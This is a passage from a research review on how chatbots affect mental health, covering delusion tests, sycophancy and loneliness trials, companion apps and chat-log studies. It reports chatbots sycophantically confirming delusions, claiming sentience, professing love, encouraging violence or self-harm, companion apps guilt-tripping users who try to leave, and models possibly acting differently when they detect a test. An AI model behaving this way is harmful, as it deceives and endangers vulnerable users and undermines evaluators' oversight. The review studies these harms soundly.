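OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but by the end of that year at least one developer was publishing test results on delusions. According to Nicholls and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 included a measure of how often the model encouraged delusions and described marked improvement over the previous generation. Anthropic has also tested models partway through existing conversations, as Nicholls and colleagues did. OpenAI reported that later updates to GPT-5 handled mental health and emotional reliance better. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused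 on catastrophic risks rather than psychological harm to users.

Training against known failures may not protect users in unfamiliar situations. The press had already publicised the danger of users stopping their medication, and all five models advised Lee to consult his prescriber first. The riskier models were much less careful when he asked about subjects such as hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models on specific scenarios, and that training in broader values would carry over better to new situations.

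Aquilina and colleagues also tested added instructions as a safeguard in the four open models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made harmful replies less common in ordinary conversations, but the benefit largely disappeared when the user had a delusion. Replies confirmed delusions significantly less often only when the model first checked for a delusion and then drafted guidance for its own reply. This depends on an accurate check, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages.

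A company could also replace a bad reply before the user sees it. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated this by finding the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, substituting a safer one and letting the conversation continue. Changing that single reply made the chatbot's replies over the next five turns modestly less concerning, by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

None of these measures brings in another person. Nicholls and colleagues reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had a notification system for threats to others, but had one for self-harm only when the user was underage. Other companies had disclosed even less about what they did.

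### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians assess the realism of 488 exchanges. The clinicians considered 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. That is reassuring about individual exchanges, but it doesn't show that a real patient would behave the same way over weeks. *K-Bench* (2026), another set of mental health tests, compared its synthetic patients with 50 real voice conversations and judged them realistic. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, the users who matter most here.

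Research on ordinary tasks gives reasons for caution about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that imitated users. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how well AI systems served real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Mental health tests with simulated users could therefore also err in either direction.

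Simulated conversations may also stop developing too soon. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used 20-turn conversations because most of its pilot conversations had converged by about turn 15. Real delusional exchanges can run to thousands of messages.

Researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic by using human writing. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the conversations, while Moore and colleagues used real ones. But in a replayed conversation the user can't react to the new model's reply, so researchers can't tell whether a safer answer would have calmed the person or driven them to a more agreeable chatbot.

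Grading is another weak point, partly because experts disagree. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a clinician and the AI grader. The AI grader agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases. Clinicians who rated conversations for K-Bench agreed on the severity of suicide risk in only 66% of comparisons. Averages over hundreds of replies are more trustworthy than the score for any one reply.

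Models might also behave differently if they detect a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited, but a model might detect an audit without saying so. Moore and colleagues worry that their anonymised transcripts contained clues, because the software had replaced names with fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles. Models that detected a test might have behaved better than usual. Grok might instead have behaved worse, because it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that Lee seemed to be role-playing, then played along without asking. A user who sounded less theatrical might get a more sober reply, though a person in a real crisis can also sound as if they are telling a story.

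Most of these studies tested the models through developer interfaces instead of the apps people use. Apps can add hidden instructions, filters and memories of earlier chats, which could make replies safer or more dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT's app and its developer interface, and between tests of the same model at different times.

Even a perfectly realistic persona couldn't show how often real users have such conversations. When the University of Oxford announced the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, it warned against reading the results as estimates of how common concerning interactions are in ordinary use. The OECD's automated monitor lists the study by Nicholls and colleagues as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior*, although the only user was a researcher playing Lee.

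## Trials and surveys of emotional use

Researchers have to study real people to measure whether users become lonelier or lose friends, because neither can happen to a simulated user. Most of the volunteers have been ordinary adults recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict, some chatted with one for weeks, and others gave up chatbots for two weeks.

### Agreement and personal conflicts

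*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from that forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic chatbot and half got one that disapproved. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance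 by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these percentages equal about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

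Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

The effects persisted after Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI. Approval had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective and, in one experiment, on those with a positive attitude to AI. The researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. That seems fair for small shifts in judgement about everyday quarrels. However, experiments of about 800 people can easily miss moderate differences between groups, and the researchers did not set out to recruit people in crisis.

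It matters more that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The live experiment also didn't establish who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o drafted its replies, and a second step removed any validating language. In one experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This strengthens the suspicion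 that criticism produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although they did not measure blame exactly.

Repeated conversations did have an effect in the longest experiment. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either used no study chatbot or had 12 conversations with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family.

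People in the sycophantic group also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing human company with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points.

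A fifth of a point is a small change, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who were not obviously vulnerable were affected too. The strength of participants' social networks, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it seemed to understand them best. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality may do little to protect them.

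### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Neither of these studies tested whether using a chatbot more makes people lonelier or more dependent on it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, looked at this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked each participant to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked).

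After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The largest difference was 0.11 on a five-point scale, in dependence between people who used the engaging voice and people who typed. The advantages faded among people who used the voices for longer each day. Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than an open choice of topic, though one might expect more dependence if intimate conversation were the main danger.

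Even these results are less reliable than results from random assignment usually are. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Time spent therefore depended partly on the format, so adjusting for it can bias the comparison between formats.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues randomised the format and topic, not the amount of use. Anyone could continue past the five-minute minimum, and those who did may have differed from the rest. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for their answers on the first day would not account for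 the breakup.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots changed people's loneliness overall. Average loneliness fell slightly, as did time with other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both. Use was also fairly light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28, so the month-long trial may reveal little about people who talk to a companion for hours every night.

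### Whether loneliness comes first

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed people four times and tested whether changes in one survey predicted changes in the next, four months later.

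Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more for company later felt lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, though Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

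Users of companion chatbots show a similar pattern over time. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were then using chatbots intensively, for companionship or to confide in, reported less time with other people in person and lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

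Their data fit that account, but they measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, the second one. Someone whose friends had moved away could have become unhappy first and then turned to Character.AI. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

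The same laboratory had earlier found lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than that association can support. Following people over time rules out some alternative explanations, but only an experiment can separate the effect of using chatbots from whatever led people to use them.

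### Two weeks without chatbots

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

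Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that abstained from chatbots for two weeks than in the one-day group. If loneliness followed a bell curve, about 54% of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Because assignment was random, lonely people's tendency to use chatbots more can't explain the result.

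About 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some abstainers wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. If chatbot use increases loneliness by replacing these conversations, it can have this slight effect even when the chatbot says nothing sycophantic or even personal.

Abstaining reduced loneliness but did not significantly improve people's mood or overall well-being. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more, but the number of minutes a day people had used AI before the trial made no difference to the fall in loneliness. The lack of a link with daily use counts against the idea that harm simply grows with it, and gives some reason to suspect that the lonely heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonely for other reasons.

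The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, so they may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, so the remaining participants may have differed between groups. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

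### Attachment to a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied the chatbot's personality in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of one of Meta's Llama models, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity to vary warmth in even steps. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about politics.

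People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the most effusive version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

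Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of a dependency, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. Warmth in the chatbot added roughly one such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. But the researchers classified people by trends in their ratings over four weeks, so someone who became slightly more attached and slightly more bored would count. The pattern is an early warning sign and does not establish that someone is emotionally dependent.

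The warm chatbots briefly lifted people's mood after a conversation, but a month of use made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, people who discussed politics improved, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. This suggests a missed benefit more than an injury, although the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

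Most of these trials recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about the effects on teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of attachment research, cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

### How companion chatbots respond to a goodbye

Companies that sell AI companions have a reason to keep people talking, and some of their chatbots pressure users to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to farewell messages for their 2025 paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or acting as if the user needed permission to leave.

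The team then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye as much as fourteenfold, though from a low base, since people seldom say much after a farewell. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more likely to abandon the app, so they may not be good for business. Outsiders can't tell whether companies design such replies or chatbots learn them in training.

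The effects on people who keep using chatbots are harder to study. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for signs of overreliance, meaning reliance that had become compulsive or exclusive or had weakened the user's own judgement. They found at least one sign in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Evidence of harm, such as distress or damage to other relationships, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

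The gap between 63% and 10.5% is a reason not to treat every sign of reliance as an injury. Neither figure is a rate for companion users in general, because the donors were volunteers and the researchers excluded conversations that were only role-play. Some harm would also not appear in the transcripts, especially if the user never mentioned it to the chatbot.

### When a companion changes or disappears

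A company can also hurt attached users by changing or withdrawing their chatbot. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users wrote that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka restored the feature for existing users the following month. De Freitas and colleagues later found that people who felt their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it.

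When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Users of general-purpose chatbots have reacted in similar ways. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days of their protests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, though given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

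Forum posts come disproportionately from the people who are most upset, so they can't show how common such distress is or how long it lasts. The trial by Kirk and colleagues studied it more systematically and found a milder form. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot when given the option.

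The retirement of GPT-4o also shows that preventing one harm can cause another. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o was much more prone to delusional replies than the later GPT-5.4. OpenAI had good reason to move people to a safer model, but losing GPT-4o hurt the users most attached to it. A notice period or help with the change might reduce that harm. Keeping an unsafe model available indefinitely would spare them the loss but leave everyone who used it exposed to its risks.

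### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to the review of attachment research, it also helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and the relief came largely from "feeling heard". The experiments covered single sessions and a week of use.

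A longer trial found less benefit from a chatbot. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 new students to two weeks of daily contact with a supportive chatbot called Sam, daily texting with an unfamiliar student, or a one-sentence journal entry each day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

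Sam did not make anyone measurably lonelier. The human pairs also had a small advantage because they had already met briefly in person. First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, suggested that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. That is plausible, but a mistake would also matter most for those users because they have the fewest people to notice if they become dependent.

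The two studies are compatible if the relief is real but short-lived, as the brief lifts in mood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggest. Benefits may last longer when a chatbot helps someone take action. In another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot were more likely to have it than people who had used the chatbot for something unrelated. So although chatbots can make people less willing to apologise, as the findings on sycophancy show, they can also help people start difficult conversations.

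The best-known evidence that chatbots can benefit mental health comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment and trained on conversations written with clinical experts. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues reported the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Both groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, and the gains were still present four weeks after treatment ended.

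These effects are far larger than any harm found in the trials of ordinary users, and they occurred in people who were already unwell, so a chatbot won't necessarily do vulnerable people more harm than good. But a waiting list is easy to outperform, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing a treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in if Therabot replied badly or a participant seemed to be at risk, whereas people who confide in Replika or ChatGPT usually have no clinician reading along.

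## Chat logs and companies' usage figures

Few trial volunteers are in crisis, and all of them know they are being studied. Logs of real conversations show what people and chatbots write to each other without a researcher's prompting. Outside researchers mostly depend on people who choose to share their logs. Companies can search millions of conversations, but they know little about what happened to the users afterwards.

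### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs for their statistical model of how delusions persist.

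Some participants answered a public call for volunteers. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

Several of the stories began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

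The team wrote 28 labels for what a message might contain, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each label fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context.

On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. Both figures are averages of each participant's rate, so a participant who shared 125 messages counts as much as one who shared 121,415. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and 15 repeatedly expressed romantic interest in it.

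Sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's introduction, but in more than 70% according to one of its charts and the summary by Moore and colleagues. Both figures rely on a broad definition, which includes telling a user that an idea is worth billions, but also encouragement and restating what the user has just said. Encouragement alone appeared in about 65% of chatbot messages, and it is probably also common when people ask for help with something like a cover letter.

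### How far to trust the labels

The researchers labelled 560 messages themselves to check the model's labels. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the majority of the human raters, and 0.61 among the humans. By that measure, the model agreed with the human raters nearly as much as they agreed with one another.

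The model also applied labels much more often than people did. Half of the 560 messages were ones it had already flagged, and the other half were chosen at random. In the random half, the model applied the label being checked to 49 messages and the human majority applied it to 25. Both applied it to 19 of the same messages, so the human majority agreed with about 39% of the model's flags.

The model applied some labels more reliably than others. The raters accepted 13 of 14 messages that it had marked as claims of sentience, but only 8 of 12 that it had marked as a user's delusional thinking. They accepted 4 of 13 that it had marked as the chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation. With about 20 messages per label, these checks are rough, but they suggest that the 21.2% for claims of sentience is more trustworthy than the 15.5% for delusional thinking.

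### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others. The chatbots responded inconsistently to these messages. A single response can count in more than one row of the table.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
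|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or, for self-harm, referred to outside help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

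Cases like this are alarming even if they are rare, but the percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but the percentages for the chatbot's replies rely on the model's labels. Human raters checked ten replies that the model had labeled as facilitating violence and ten labeled as facilitating self-harm, and agreed with only three labels in each group. The true shares could therefore be well below the reported 33.3% for violence and 9.9% for self-harm. The paper's text also gives the share for encouraging violence as 17%, perhaps because the researchers confused it with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

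Most of these messages came from very few people. Only three participants wrote more than four messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two wrote more than four about violence. The table therefore mostly describes how chatbots treated a few people over many conversations. It can show that a widely used chatbot sometimes encouraged a user in crisis. The same team later used its DelusionEval tests to examine this behavior in newer models.

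### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation and estimated how many more would follow. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high.

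A chatbot that professes love may well keep people talking, but the analysis did not adjust for differences between people. Someone who is already infatuated will both write romantic messages and stay longer. Three participants also supplied more than half of all the messages, so one or two people's habits could strongly influence the result. A better test would randomly vary whether a chatbot expresses affection, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth in their month-long trial.

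### Why 19 chosen cases cannot give a rate

This study cannot establish how common delusional spirals are among chatbot users, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and kept the logs that contained delusions. They would have found much the same material whether such spirals affect one user in a thousand or one in a million.

The percentages of messages have the same limitation. The finding that 15.5% of users' messages were delusional comes from people chosen because they had delusions, so it can't be applied to the typical ChatGPT user. The logs also can't show which chatbot behaviours are dangerous, because some of the same behaviours may be common in chats that end well. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such delusional experiences may be rare, and that their labels can describe delusional conversations but not distinguish them from others.

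The study also has little information about who is at risk. Only four participants, three men and one woman between 30 and 55, gave their age and sex. Some had mentioned earlier psychiatric diagnoses in their chats, but the researchers had no medical records. Starting with ordinary uses such as career advice or screenwriting doesn't show that the users were well at the time.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

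The best-known rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October. It estimated how many of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The company's chief executive had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so a share of 0.07% comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people.

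| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

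These numbers are easy to misdescribe. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever they were using ChatGPT for. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* arrived at the same 560,000 but described them as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

If the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania had stayed the same, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 would include 840,000 such people. But OpenAI has changed its models since it estimated that share, and its users may have changed too. It also warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. So a higher number in a future report would not by itself show that more people were unwell.

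### When most alarms are false

OpenAI acknowledged that finding rare conversations means accepting some false alarms, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users:

- 700 show signs, and the detector flags 630 of them;
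- 999,300 do not, and the detector flags about 999 of them.

It flags 1,629 people in all, and is right about 630 of them, or 39%. Although it makes a mistake about only one unaffected user in a thousand, there are so many unaffected users that most of its alarms are false. In general, if *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of other users that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alarms is

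*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching every real case would raise the share only to 41%. Cutting wrong flags to 0.01% would raise it to 86%.

The same errors can distort an estimated rate. Someone who counted this detector's alarms would conclude that 0.16% of users showed signs, more than twice the true figure. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would give a rate of 0.1% even if nobody had symptoms. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07%, so its system must wrongly flag fewer users, or the company must have corrected for the errors. If OpenAI only counted alarms, and its detector caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true rate would be only about 0.02%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates alongside the estimates, so outsiders can't correct them.

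Detectors also miss people who hide suicidal thoughts or refer to them with a euphemism that the system doesn't recognise, which would make the estimate too low. Safeguards built on detection can fail as well. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of such failures in the month that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use.

Having people review every alarm would help, but it would be hard to do because the hypothetical detector would flag 1.3 million of 800 million users each week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

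### Distress in a chat and its cause

Even a perfect detector of distress could not show whether the chatbot had caused or worsened it. For example, a man who has believed for years that his neighbours are spying on him might tell ChatGPT about it. OpenAI's estimate would include him whether the chatbot strengthened the belief, calmed him down or made no difference.

ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so many of them would be psychotic or suicidal even if it had never harmed anyone. To estimate how many cases it causes, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been ill without it. Comparing users with the general population would help but wouldn't be enough, because people may turn to a chatbot more when they are lonely or unwell. Medical records can sometimes show when an illness began, which a week of chats usually can't.

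The figure for emotional attachment is a little different, because people can become attached to ChatGPT only by using it. But OpenAI counted potential signs of attachment, and did not establish that these users had lost friends or neglected their work, or that they would have been less lonely without the chatbot.

Data on how ChatGPT replied to these users would be more informative. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so the 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

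OpenAI published scores on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, in which the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. But it had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautioned that the error rates did not represent average use.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rating both the chatbot's replies and the user's condition. They studied "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

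A smaller Claude model first removed conversations that were very unlikely to cause harm, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a severe rating meant the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The ratings measure a conversation's potential to mislead someone, whether or not it did.

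Anthropic found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate was roughly 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs.

That 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might have misled someone. Suppose a thousand people each have ten conversations in a week. At Anthropic's rate, about eight of those 10,000 conversations would be severe. They might involve eight different people, or one person who returned eight times. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they can't say which is more common.

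Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with them. In some conversations, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN", treating coincidences and technical glitches as evidence. Claude less often made things up outright. Most of these exchanges escalated as users asked for confirmation and then built on it, much as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of a delusional spiral.

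### Signs that users were misled

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted in a way they regretted. They found signs of a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of regretted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that the words had not felt like their own. Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and seemed to go on believing it.

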